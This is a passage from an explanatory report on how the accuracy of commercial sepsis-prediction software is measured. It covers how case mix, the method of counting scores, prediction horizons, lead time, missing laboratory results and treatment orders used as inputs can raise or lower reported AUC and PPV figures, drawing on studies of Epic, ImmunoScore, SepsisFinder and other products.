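The mix of cases matters as well as the mix of non-cases. Patients with community-onset sepsis have it when they arrive or develop it soon afterward from an infection they already had. Hospital-onset sepsis develops days into a stay, often while the patient is recovering from another serious illness. Wong and colleagues suspect, based on differences between their four health systems, that Epic's version 2 is better at finding community-onset sepsis.

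Prenosis measured a similar contrast directly for ImmunoScore. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues found that the full scores gave an AUC of 0.84 for the 99 patients who already had sepsis and 0.76 for the 52 who developed it later, using the same non-cases for both groups. The risk categories alone gave rough AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75.

Because the non-cases were the same, the overall AUC is an average weighted by the number of cases:

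(99 × 0.84 + 52 × 0.76) / 151 = 0.81.

If the numbers had been reversed, with 52 patients who already had sepsis and 99 who developed it later, the AUC would have been 0.79. Bhargava and colleagues combined the two groups after consulting the FDA, because doctors treat patients in both groups similarly. Combining them is reasonable for a test that helps a doctor decide on antibiotics.

The difference in AUC is smaller for SepsisFinder. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* (Valik, Ward and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 26,550 hospital admissions, excluding intensive care. The study counted sepsis as hospital-onset if it began more than four days after admission. The AUC was 0.953 for community-onset sepsis and 0.935 for hospital-onset sepsis, but the AUPRC fell from 0.184 to 0.021.

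At a threshold that caught 85% of cases, the PPV fell from 8.5% for community-onset sepsis to 1.3% for hospital-onset sepsis. It fell mostly because hospital-onset sepsis was rarer, with 393 cases compared with 2,209 community-onset cases. Hospital-onset sepsis was also somewhat harder to distinguish, which raised the false-alarm rate from 8.3% to 11.5%, but this accounts for only a small part of the fall.

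Alerts did come earlier for hospital-onset sepsis. The median lead time was 18 hours, compared with two hours for all sepsis, at a threshold that caught about 85% of all cases. The software has far more time to issue a warning for a patient who has been in hospital for a week than for one who arrives already ill.

The AUC can be higher even when sepsis begins later. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the median onset of Sepsis-3 was 35 hours after arrival for direct admissions and 2.9 hours for patients admitted from the emergency department, yet the AUC was higher for direct admissions (0.80 against 0.75). As with SEP-1, later onset gives the score more time to rise, which may offset the greater difficulty of the cases.

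Some tests leave out the earliest cases. Because Epic's scores are unreliable before the first blood count, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15% in Oregon, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% in Michigan.

These exclusions make the 60% sensitivity at each system less uniform than it looks. If all the excluded patients counted as missed, the same thresholds would catch 54% of cases at Emory and only 42% in Michigan. That standard is harsh, because no software can give much warning of sepsis that begins within minutes of arrival. But a hospital needs to include these patients when it estimates how many of its sepsis cases will trigger a useful alert.

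### The patients behind the vendors' figures

The vendors' samples range from nearly everyone in the hospital to a small group whom doctors already suspect of having a serious infection.

| Product and test | Patients included | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, in the FDA file | Adults in emergency departments, wards and intensive care | 3% | Not given |
| Sepsis Watch, in Ohio | Emergency arrivals, for their first 36 hours | 1% to 4% | 0.92 |
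| SepsisFinder, in Valik and colleagues | Hospital admissions, outside intensive care | 10% | 0.95 |
| ImmunoScore, in Bhargava and colleagues | Patients with a blood-culture order | 22% | 0.81 |
| ImmunoScore, in Watson and colleagues | Patients with a blood-culture order | 35% | 0.82 |

Including all adults tends to raise the AUC. Testing only emergency arrivals has a similar effect and also leaves out most hospital-onset sepsis. Neither public account of Epic's own version 2 figures specifies whether the sample included people who went home from the emergency department. At Mass General Brigham, that choice changed the AUC by more than 0.1 under Sepsis-3.

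Testing only in intensive care should lower the AUC, other things being equal, because it excludes many patients who are easy to identify as not having sepsis. But different vendors' tests usually differ in other ways too. AlgoDx reports an AUC of 0.90 for NAVOY Sepsis in intensive care, compared with 0.76 for Epic's version 2 in Mass General Brigham's intensive care units. NAVOY may be better at this task, but AlgoDx tested it on different patients and over a shorter period before onset.

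Smaller exclusions can matter too. According to the FDA's file, TREWS has not been validated in maternity units, in patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes or in trauma patients who are not yet stable. Surgery and trauma can cause a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a high white-cell count without infection, so a validation study that leaves these patients out probably has fewer false alarms that look like real sepsis. ImmunoScore has not been validated specifically in intensive care or labor and delivery.

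A sample defined by blood-culture orders also depends on doctors' habits. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that doctors sometimes order a culture with little suspicion of infection and sometimes suspect an infection without ordering one. If a hospital cultures almost everyone with a fever, its sample will include many patients in whom sepsis is easy to rule out, so ImmunoScore's AUC may be higher there than at a hospital that orders cultures sparingly.

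A large and varied sample does not solve the problem either. Dascena's team used records from 461 US hospitals in *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction* (Burdick, Pino and colleagues, 2020). Such variety helps to show whether a model works in many places. But pooling the patients also creates pairs in which the case comes from one hospital and the non-case from another, a comparison no doctor has to make. In Watson and colleagues' study, ImmunoScore's AUC was 0.82 for the pooled patients but averaged 0.80 across the seven hospitals. Part of that gap may arise because the average gives small hospitals as much weight as large ones.

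Bayesian Health argues that its broad population makes the task harder. In CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, Neri Cohen, who heads the company's clinical enterprise, calls finding sepsis before a clinician suspects it a "needle-in-a-haystack problem." The rarity of sepsis in a broad population does lower the PPV, but including more patients who are obviously well raises the AUC.

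The narrower comparison is usually more useful to a doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics. Patients with pneumonia, heart failure or a bad reaction to surgery are the difficult ones, because they may look alike for hours. A system with an AUC of 0.75 among these patients could help the doctor more than one with an AUC of 0.90 across the whole emergency department.

But the narrower sample cannot show whether a monitor would detect sepsis that nobody suspects. A hospital buying a monitor needs separate AUC and PPV figures for emergency, ward and intensive-care patients, and for patients whom no doctor has yet investigated for infection.

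### The limits of adjustment

Statistical methods can estimate how much of a change in AUC comes from case mix. Nieboer and colleagues use a benchmark called the model-based AUC. A researcher simulates whether each patient in the new sample has the disease, using the model's predicted risk as the probability, and calculates the AUC from the simulated outcomes. The researcher repeats this at least 100 times and averages the results. The average is the AUC to expect in these patients if every predicted risk is correct.

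Nieboer and colleagues applied this method to a model for predicting death after a brain injury, which had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it. In 14 other studies, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. In one, the AUC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the small drop came almost entirely from less varied patients. In another, the AUC rose to 0.72, but the patients were more varied and the benchmark was 0.77, so the model had become less accurate.

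The benchmark is hard to apply to commercial sepsis systems because it requires every patient's predicted risk, which vendors rarely publish, and treats those predictions as true probabilities. Epic's scores are not probabilities, so a researcher would first have to convert them, and a poor conversion would make the benchmark misleading.

Researchers also disagree about what a gap between the observed AUC and the benchmark means. Nieboer and colleagues take it to mean that the model fits the new patients poorly. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, attributes it to case mix. Nieboer and colleagues' reading fits the calculation better, because the benchmark uses the new patients and so already reflects their case mix.

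A hospital might also take a vendor's AUCs for emergency, ward and intensive-care patients and average them, weighted by its own mix of patients. That average would leave out every pair in which the case and the non-case come from different groups. This is why, at Mass General Brigham, the weighted average under ASE was 0.68 but the actual AUC was 0.85. The hospital can calculate the missing comparisons only from individual patients' scores.

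A score that everyone can calculate might compensate for the missing data. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) uses vital signs, oxygen use and level of consciousness. It had an AUC of 0.69 among Watson and colleagues' patients, while its updated version, NEWS2, had an AUC of 0.87 among Valik and colleagues' patients. The versions and the testing methods differed slightly, but the gap suggests that sepsis was easier to predict in the patients used to test SepsisFinder.

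Comparing each product with NEWS still does not establish which is better. ImmunoScore had the larger gain in AUC, at 0.13 over NEWS, compared with 0.08 over NEWS2 for SepsisFinder. But SepsisFinder had the larger proportional reduction in pairs placed in the wrong order, from 13% to 5% (about three fifths), compared with 31% to 18% (about two fifths) for ImmunoScore.

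## How far ahead the prediction looks and how scores are counted

At three hospitals in the Boston area, version 2 of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.86 or 0.62, depending on how researchers counted its scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports both figures for the same 31,951 hospital visits and the same definition of sepsis. The higher figure uses one score per visit, and the lower one uses hour-by-hour scores.

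A system that calculates a score every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores during a long visit, and an evaluator has to decide which ones go into the AUC. Three methods are common. Encounter-level evaluation uses the highest score of each visit, up to time zero in patients with sepsis and up to discharge in the others. Prediction-level evaluation uses every score, counting each one as a case if sepsis begins within a set period afterward, called the prediction horizon. Fixed-time evaluation takes each sepsis patient's score from a set number of hours before time zero and compares it with one score from each patient without sepsis.

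### Three AUCs from one set of scores

In this invented example, a model scores five patients once an hour. Sepsis begins at hour 5 in patients A and B, so their scores stop at hour 4. The other three never have sepsis and go home after their last score.

| Patient | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sepsis at hour 5 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | | |
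| B, sepsis at hour 5 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 25 | | |
| C, no sepsis | 15 | 10 | 5 | | | |
| D, no sepsis | 10 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 10 | |
| E, no sepsis | 30 | 35 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

An encounter-level AUC uses the highest score from each encounter. These are 70 and 45 for the cases and 15, 35 and 60 for the non-cases. Of the six pairs of a case and a non-case, only B and E are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

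For a prediction-level AUC with a two-hour horizon, the scores of A and B at hours 3 and 4 are the cases. The other 18 scores, including those of A and B at hours 1 and 2, are non-cases. The case has the higher score in 55 of the 4 × 18 = 72 pairs, so the AUC is 55/72, or 0.76.

Two hours before onset, A scores 50 and B scores 25. At the same hour, C, D and E score 5, 35 and 30. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the fixed-time AUC is 0.67.

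All three calculations are correct, but they compare different things. The first compares patients by their highest scores, the second compares scores from moments when sepsis is close with scores from moments when it isn't, and the third compares patients' scores at one chosen moment.

The length of the horizon also affects the PPV, as it did in Houston. At an alert threshold of 40, the model alerts twice for A, twice for B and once for E. With a two-hour horizon, only A's alerts count as correct, so the PPV is 40%. With a four-hour horizon, B's alerts also count as correct and the PPV doubles to 80%, although the staff would receive the same five alerts.

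### Longer stays and false alerts

Patient E's score of 60 at hour 4 lowered the encounter-level AUC. If E had gone home after hour 3, E's highest score would have been 35 and the AUC would have been 1. The same model would have had a higher AUC only because it had less time to make an error.

The effect could be large in a real hospital. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median number of scores per patient was 11 at MetroHealth and 93 at Michigan. If each score of a well patient had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alert would be 1 − 0.99¹¹ = 10% with 11 scores and 61% with 93.

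A patient's scores are not independent. Someone who scores 12 now will probably score about 12 in fifteen minutes, so each extra score adds only a small new risk of a false alert. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, about 4% of all scores from patients without sepsis were high enough for an alert in Michigan, and about 3% were at MetroHealth. If scores were independent, a patient with the median number of scores would have had a 98% chance of a false alert in Michigan and a 28% chance at MetroHealth. The actual shares of visits without sepsis that had one were 17% and 4%. Extra scores therefore raise the chance of a false alert much less than independence would imply, but they still raise it. False alerts were only slightly more common per score in Michigan than at MetroHealth, but about four times as common per visit.

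Length of stay can raise or lower the encounter-level AUC. Patients with sepsis accumulate scores only until time zero, while other patients accumulate them until they leave. In Michigan, sepsis began a median of 8.7 hours after arrival, and patients without sepsis stayed for a median of about 17 hours, so a typical patient without sepsis had about twice as long to produce a high score. At MetroHealth, both medians were about five hours. Michigan's longer stays may be one reason for its lower encounter-level AUC (0.82 against 0.92), in addition to its more complicated patients. They can't be the only reason, because Michigan also had the lower AUC when every score counted separately.

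At the Tufts Medicine system's Boston-area hospitals, the difference in length of stay probably raised the AUC. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it. The researchers used each case's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and each non-case's highest score over the whole stay. They argue that short stays give non-cases too few chances of a false alert, that this method ignores any false alerts cases had more than eight hours before onset, and that the resulting AUC does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision. Some of the bias may cancel out, though, because a quarter of the non-cases stayed for more than 30 hours and had many more chances of a high score than the cases did.

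### Choosing a moment for patients without sepsis

Fixed-time evaluation largely avoids this problem by using one score per patient. Its result is also easy to state, for example as the model's accuracy six hours before sepsis. But patients without sepsis have no time zero to count back from, so the analyst must choose when to take their scores.

The systematic review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* describes three ways to choose when to take a non-case's score. If a case developed sepsis 30 hours into a 40-hour stay, the analyst can take the non-case's score three quarters of the way through that patient's stay, 30 hours after admission, or at a random time. Some researchers use the end of the stay instead. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study of septic shock that used the last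 recorded moment of each non-case's admission.

This choice can affect the AUC more than the model does. In the invented example, comparing everyone at the same hour gave an AUC of 0.67. If the analyst instead uses the last scores of C, D and E, which are 5, 10 and 10, both cases score higher than all three non-cases and the AUC is 1. Patients about to go home usually look well, so they are easy to tell apart from patients about to develop sepsis.

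Fixed-time evaluation also depends on knowing how long a patient has until sepsis begins, which nobody at the bedside knows. Evaluating the system at exactly six hours before onset leaves out the many other scores it produces before and after that moment. The method can show how early the first signs appear in the data, but not how the system performs over a whole shift.

An algorithm that does well in a fixed-time test can do badly when it has to predict repeatedly. Lauritsen and colleagues trained five algorithms on one set of Danish hospital records and tested them in several ways. Extra trees, which averages many partly random decision trees, had the highest AUC in the fixed-time test (0.906) but the lowest when the algorithms made predictions throughout the stay (0.566). XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, ranked fourth in the fixed-time test (0.777) and first when predicting throughout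 the stay (0.756).

The team retrained the algorithms for each test, so the training changed along with the way scores were counted. The repeated-prediction data had one case for every 750 non-cases, compared with one for every 15 in the fixed-time data, and this imbalance may have made it harder to learn from. A buyer who saw only the fixed-time AUCs would still have chosen the algorithm that performed worst as a monitor.

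### The BerlinICU study

A better test of the counting methods keeps the model the same. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a team at the Charité hospital in Berlin did this with a neural network that estimates every hour whether sepsis will begin within six hours. The team trained the network on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of American intensive-care records, then applied it without retraining to BerlinICU, a set of 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units from 2012 to 2021. Of these admissions, 4,134 (10.3%) involved sepsis.

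Each AUC was calculated twice. The first calculation used each non-case's record until discharge or the seventh day, whichever came first. The second paired each non-case with a random case whose sepsis began no later than the end of the non-case's record, and cut off that record at the hour the case's sepsis began. This "onset matching" gives the two groups similar periods of observation.

| Method | AUC in Berlin | Change with matching, Berlin | AUC on the American test data | Change with matching, American data |
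|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-level, six-hour horizon | 0.67 | Minimal | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Fixed-time, six hours before onset | 0.61 | Minimal | Slightly above 0.84 | −0.14 |
| Encounter-level | About 0.67 | +0.08 | Below 0.84 | +0.04 |

In Berlin, the same network could therefore have an AUC of 0.61 or roughly 0.75 on the same admissions, depending on the method. That gap is almost as large as the drop from 0.84 to 0.67 when the network moved from American to German patients. The definition of sepsis also changed in that move, because BerlinICU contained no culture results and the team instead inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

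Matching raised the encounter-level AUC because the non-cases had longer records than the cases, and so more chances to score high by luck. It lowered the fixed-time AUC on the American data because it removed patients who were about to leave, who were easy to tell apart from the cases. A reader who knows only that a study matched its patients can't tell whether matching raised or lowered the vendor's AUC.

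Without matching, fixed-time evaluation also gave the highest of the three AUCs on the American data but the lowest on the Berlin data. A buyer therefore can't convert one kind of AUC into another by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

The choice of method affected which model looked better. The network did better than logistic regression, a much simpler technique, in nearly every comparison in the main results, but without matching, logistic regression had the higher fixed-time AUC in Berlin.

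The Berlin team recommends prediction-level evaluation without matching, because a real monitor keeps scoring patients until they leave, including in the easy last hours. This is sensible for a system that runs continuously, but a plain count of scores gives more weight to patients who stay longer. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of the patients in the four-system study had 18 scores or fewer and a quarter had 402 or more, so a patient in the second group would count at least 22 times as much as one in the first. The Berlin team weighted the scores to correct for this.

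They also calculated that, at a threshold with 80% sensitivity, the network would have produced 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day, for Berlin patients without sepsis. Silencing further alarms for four hours after each one would have cut this to about three a day. For the American patients, it would have cut alarms from six a day to between one and two.

### Four health systems, three horizons

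Wong and colleagues calculated encounter-level and prediction-level results for version 2 of Epic's model. For the prediction-level results, they used three time windows, counting a score as a case if sepsis began within four hours, within 12 hours or at any point in the rest of the stay. They kept the thresholds that had caught 60% of cases at the encounter level.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
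|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, encounter-level | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, 4-hour horizon | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUC, 12-hour horizon | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| AUC, rest of the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity, 4-hour horizon | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Number needed to evaluate, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Number needed to evaluate, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
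| Number needed to evaluate, rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Every system's AUC is highest at the encounter level, but the gap varies. Moving to a four-hour horizon lowers the AUC by 0.07 in Michigan and 0.03 in Oregon. With the longest horizon, Emory's AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.76 and falls below Oregon's, which it had exceeded by 0.05.

Lengthening the horizon lowers the AUC but improves the number needed to evaluate. In Michigan, the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.72 as the horizon grows from four hours to the rest of the stay, while the number needed to evaluate falls from 69 to 8. The AUC drops because the cases include scores from days before sepsis began, when the patient may have looked no sicker than other patients. The number needed to evaluate improves because an alert still counts as correct if sepsis begins much later. A vendor could accurately quote the AUC from a short horizon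 and the number needed to evaluate from a long one.

These numbers do not directly measure nurses' workload, because the calculation counts individual scores. A patient whose score stays high for three hours contributes a dozen of them, so the same case of sepsis or the same false alarm can be counted many times. Wong and colleagues nevertheless describe the 12-hour result as 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis.

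At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found a smaller fall in AUC under Sepsis-3, from 0.89 at the encounter level to 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Under SEP-1, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.86. SEP-1's advantage over Sepsis-3 shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, so the effect of changing the definition depends partly on how the evaluator counts scores.

The Tufts researchers also used an eight-hour horizon, but their prediction-level AUC was only 0.62. Mass General Brigham had trained the model on its own records, while Tufts ran Epic's general version. Tufts also combined the scores differently. The researchers calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission, using each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, and then averaged these AUCs. Each pair therefore contains two patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time.

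An AUC that pools all hours also includes pairs in which one patient has just arrived and the other has been there for days, and these pairs are often easy to rank correctly. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold of 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. A pooled AUC would be higher partly because the model scores new arrivals higher, which a rule based only on time since admission could do almost as well. Tufts did not publish a pooled figure, so it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

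The PPV at Tufts fell along with the AUC, from 14.5% at the encounter level (about six false alerts for every true one) to about 4% at the prediction level (about 24).

When the Tufts researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early to count as correct, and the muting then hides the later alerts that would have counted. The drop is partly due to the scoring rule, since a clinician who responded to the early alert might already be watching the patient closely. Still, an AUC calculated from raw scores may not describe the alerts that staff receive.

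### Horizon and lead time

The prediction horizon is a choice the evaluator makes, and the lead time is a result. The systems' published results use very different horizons.

| System and source | When sepsis must occur, or when the test takes the score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 2, Epic's own figures in Wong and colleagues | Not given | 0.83–0.86 |
| InSight, 2018 paper | At onset | 0.92 |
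| NAVOY Sepsis, 2021 paper | Up to 3 hours before onset | 0.90 |
| Sepsis Watch, in Bedoya and colleagues | Model predicts 4 hours ahead, test uses 12-hour blocks | 0.88 |
| ImmunoScore, FDA summary | Sepsis within 24 hours, including sepsis already present | 0.81 |
| TREWS, FDA file | Flag within 24 hours of onset, before or after | Not given |
| Dascena's severe sepsis algorithm, in Burdick and colleagues | 48 hours before onset | 0.75 |

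Epic's public figures have no stated prediction horizon, so outside researchers have chosen their own for version 2, from four hours to the whole stay. Other developers mostly use short horizons. Of the 42 studies in *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records*, only eight predicted sepsis 12 hours or more ahead.

In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) describe Sepsis Watch's AUC of 0.88 as the value for predicting sepsis within four hours. But to measure overall performance, they divided each stay into 12-hour blocks and took the highest score in each. A high score counted as correct if it fell in the block immediately before sepsis. This is a compromise between the encounter-level and prediction-level methods. Each block offers a similar number of chances for a high score, so a long stay adds more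 blocks rather than raising the peak score.

AUC can fall as lead time grows because the signs of sepsis are usually weaker further from onset. On the American data in the BerlinICU study, the fixed-time AUC reached 0.92 one hour before onset, well above its value at six hours. The prediction-level AUC rose from 0.84 with a six-hour horizon to 0.87 with a one-hour horizon. A vendor can often raise its AUC by testing closer to onset, when an alert would give staff less time to act.

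Short horizons also penalize early alerts. In the invented example, the model first alerts for patient B at hour 1, four hours before sepsis. That is the longest lead time of any patient, but under a two-hour horizon the alert counts as a false alarm.

The same conflict appears in Bedoya and colleagues' results. With the threshold set to allow three alarms an hour across the hospital, Sepsis Watch detected 10.5 of 17.9 cases a day, with a median lead time of five hours. For a quarter of the detected cases, the lead time was 20 hours or more. An alert 20 hours ahead falls outside the last 12-hour block, so it would count as an error in the AUC calculation even though it counts as a success in the lead-time results.

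Lead time also depends on the alert threshold, whereas the AUC does not. In the example, lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 would move patient A's first alert from hour 3 to hour 2, but it would also trigger a false alert for patient D. A vendor that quotes a lead time with an AUC should therefore state the threshold used and the number of false alerts at that threshold.

A long lead time may also depend more on the patients than on the software. Michigan and Oregon had the lowest encounter-level AUCs of the four health systems but the longest median lead times, at 7.3 and 10.3 hours. Emory had an AUC of 0.90 but a median lead time of only 1.9 hours. Sepsis began earlier at Emory, a median of 3.7 hours after arrival, so even a perfect model would have had little time to give a warning.

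*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a higher average AUC in the 22 studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead (0.93) than in the eight that predicted it up to four hours ahead (0.89). The confidence intervals overlap, and the reviewers chose the four-hour cutoff after seeing the studies. Sepsis is unlikely to be easier to predict further ahead, so the difference more likely comes from the patients, definitions and methods, or from chance.

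A high AUC at a very long horizon may also mean that a model has learned something other than sepsis. The Berlin team tested horizons of up to 100 hours partly to check for this. The AUC fell toward chance in Berlin, as expected if the network was detecting signs of approaching sepsis. It remained elevated on the American data, which suggests that the network may have been picking up general frailty or practices at the hospital where it was trained. Burdick and colleagues' AUC of 0.75 at 48 hours may have a similar explanation. Such a score might still help a hospital decide whom to observe more closely, but it would give a doctor little reason to start antibiotics.

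## What data the model sees, and whether treatment has already begun

An alert can come well before time zero but after a doctor has begun to act. Suppose the woman with the cough was confused and had a fast pulse, so her doctor ordered a lactate test at 12:45. Her alert at 13:30 would still count as an hour early under Sepsis-3 as Dutta and colleagues time it, but the doctor would already have suspected something serious. If an evaluator counted only the scores from before the lactate order, her highest might be 16, and she would be a missed case at a threshold of 25.

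Orders can also change the score itself, because some models use them as inputs.

### The inputs of the main products

Most sepsis models need between 5 and 20 routine inputs, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2025 systematic review. These usually include vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts such as age. The review also lists treatments such as antibiotics, fluids and ventilation as common inputs. About one in ten of the reviewed studies used the text of clinicians' notes or imaging reports.

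| Product | Vital signs | Laboratory results | Nursing assessments | Orders, drugs or procedures | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSight | Six | No | No | No | No |
| Epic version 1 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes, including antibiotics | Not listed |
| Epic version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, drugs given and procedures | No |
| ImmunoScore | Six | 15, including two infection biomarkers | No | No | No |

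Epic studied hundreds of candidate variables for version 1 and kept 50. Emily Barey, the company's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that these included laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other diseases and past hospital visits (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*). Wong and colleagues confirm that the medications included antibiotics.

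*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic chose 66 features from 900 candidates for version 2. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites company documents showing that Epic was reducing its reliance on antibiotic orders, but some reliance may remain. Dutta and colleagues list "medication administration" among the inputs but do not name the drugs, so an outsider can't tell whether giving an antibiotic still raises the score.

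Prenosis has been more open about ImmunoScore. Bhargava and colleagues publish all 22 inputs, which are age, six vital signs and 15 laboratory values. Procalcitonin, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure influence the score most. The inputs include no orders or treatments, and every patient in the study had a blood-culture order, so the presence of that order could not have raised the model's AUC.

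Some newer models use notes. Brann, Sterling and colleagues, who all work at Vital Software, tried to predict sepsis from what nurses write when patients arrive in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues think reading notes might also improve future versions of Epic's model, and give "suspicion of infection" as an example of what software could extract. That would probably raise the AUC, but doctors don't need software to alert them to infections they already suspect.

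### Missing and late results

A model has to produce a score even when some results are missing. In a regression, the simplest solution is to assume a missing result is normal. Suppose a model starts every patient at −4, then adds 0.8 for fast breathing and 1.0 for a high white-cell count. It converts a total of *x* to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

A patient with fast breathing has a total of −3.2, or a risk of 4%, while the blood count is still in the laboratory. When a high count comes back, the total rises to −2.2 and the risk to 10%, although the patient may be no sicker than an hour before. At a hospital with a slower laboratory, the rise might come after time zero, too late to count, and the same model would then have a lower AUC for the same kind of patients.

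For version 2 of Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues assumed that patients with no record of oxygen treatment were breathing room air, but left all other missing values blank. Tree models that accept blanks usually learn from the training records which branch to use when a result is missing, so the absence of a test can affect the score.

In an invented set of 10,000 visits, 9,000 patients had no lactate test, and 90 of them (1%) had sepsis. Another 600 had a normal lactate, and 48 of them (8%) had sepsis. The remaining 400 had a high lactate, and 100 of them (25%) had sepsis. A decision tree trained on these records would give a patient with a normal lactate eight times the risk of an untested patient, even though a normal result is reassuring. The extra risk comes from whatever worried the doctor enough to order the test.

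A rule that checked only whether anyone had measured lactate would flag 148 of the 238 cases (62%) and 852 of the 9,762 non-cases (9%). Its AUC would be 0.77, even though it uses no test results. So if a developer removes antibiotic orders from a model's inputs, the remaining inputs may still reflect the doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

ImmunoScore requires 12 of its inputs and estimates any missing values among the other 10, which include lactate. Its score should therefore depend less on whether a doctor ordered a lactate test, but the estimate may be too low when a patient has a high lactate that nobody measured. The software accepts laboratory results up to 24 hours old. It uses the worst value of each vital sign from the previous six hours, such as the highest temperature or lowest blood pressure, so a fever that has passed still counts.

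### How orders can inflate the AUC

Suppose the regression model also adds 1.5 to its score when a doctor orders an antibiotic. The score for the patient with fast breathing and a high white-cell count goes from −2.2 to −0.7, which raises the predicted risk from 10% to 33%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the order triggers an alert. If the patient meets the sepsis criteria an hour later, the alert counts as correct and helps the AUC, but the doctor had already decided to treat.

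Researchers call this problem label leakage because information about the answer gets into the inputs. Version 1 was especially prone to it because Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh said in the IHPI article that the model was therefore built to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

Early tests at other hospitals found that version 1's alerts often came late. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals. The score reached the threshold of 5 a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test. Much of the delay may have come from how the hospitals set up the model. It did not run in their emergency departments, and patients received their first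 score a median of seven hours after admission.

Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a study of 226 patients with infections. Many alerts from version 1 of the model came well after the antibiotic order, and several patients with sepsis never triggered an alert.

### Version 1 before the first sign of treatment

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act. The study covered 77,582 adult hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis, defined as meeting either the CDC's surveillance criteria or those of SEP-1, occurred in 3,766 (4.9%).

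Four kinds of order counted as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The first order was for lactate in 47% of cases, antibiotics in 24% and blood cultures in 20%.

The team then calculated the AUC several times, each time using patients' highest scores up to a different cutoff time. The sensitivities and PPVs are for a score threshold of 6.

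| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before fluids | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Before antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before blood cultures | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before lactate or blood cultures | 0.49 | – | – |
| Before any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC of 0.87 is a poor measure of early warning because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. For scores from before any of the four orders, the AUC was slightly worse than chance. The PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so flagged patients were about as likely to develop it as patients overall.

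Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’*. Another explanation is that the model had less data before treatment began. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria.

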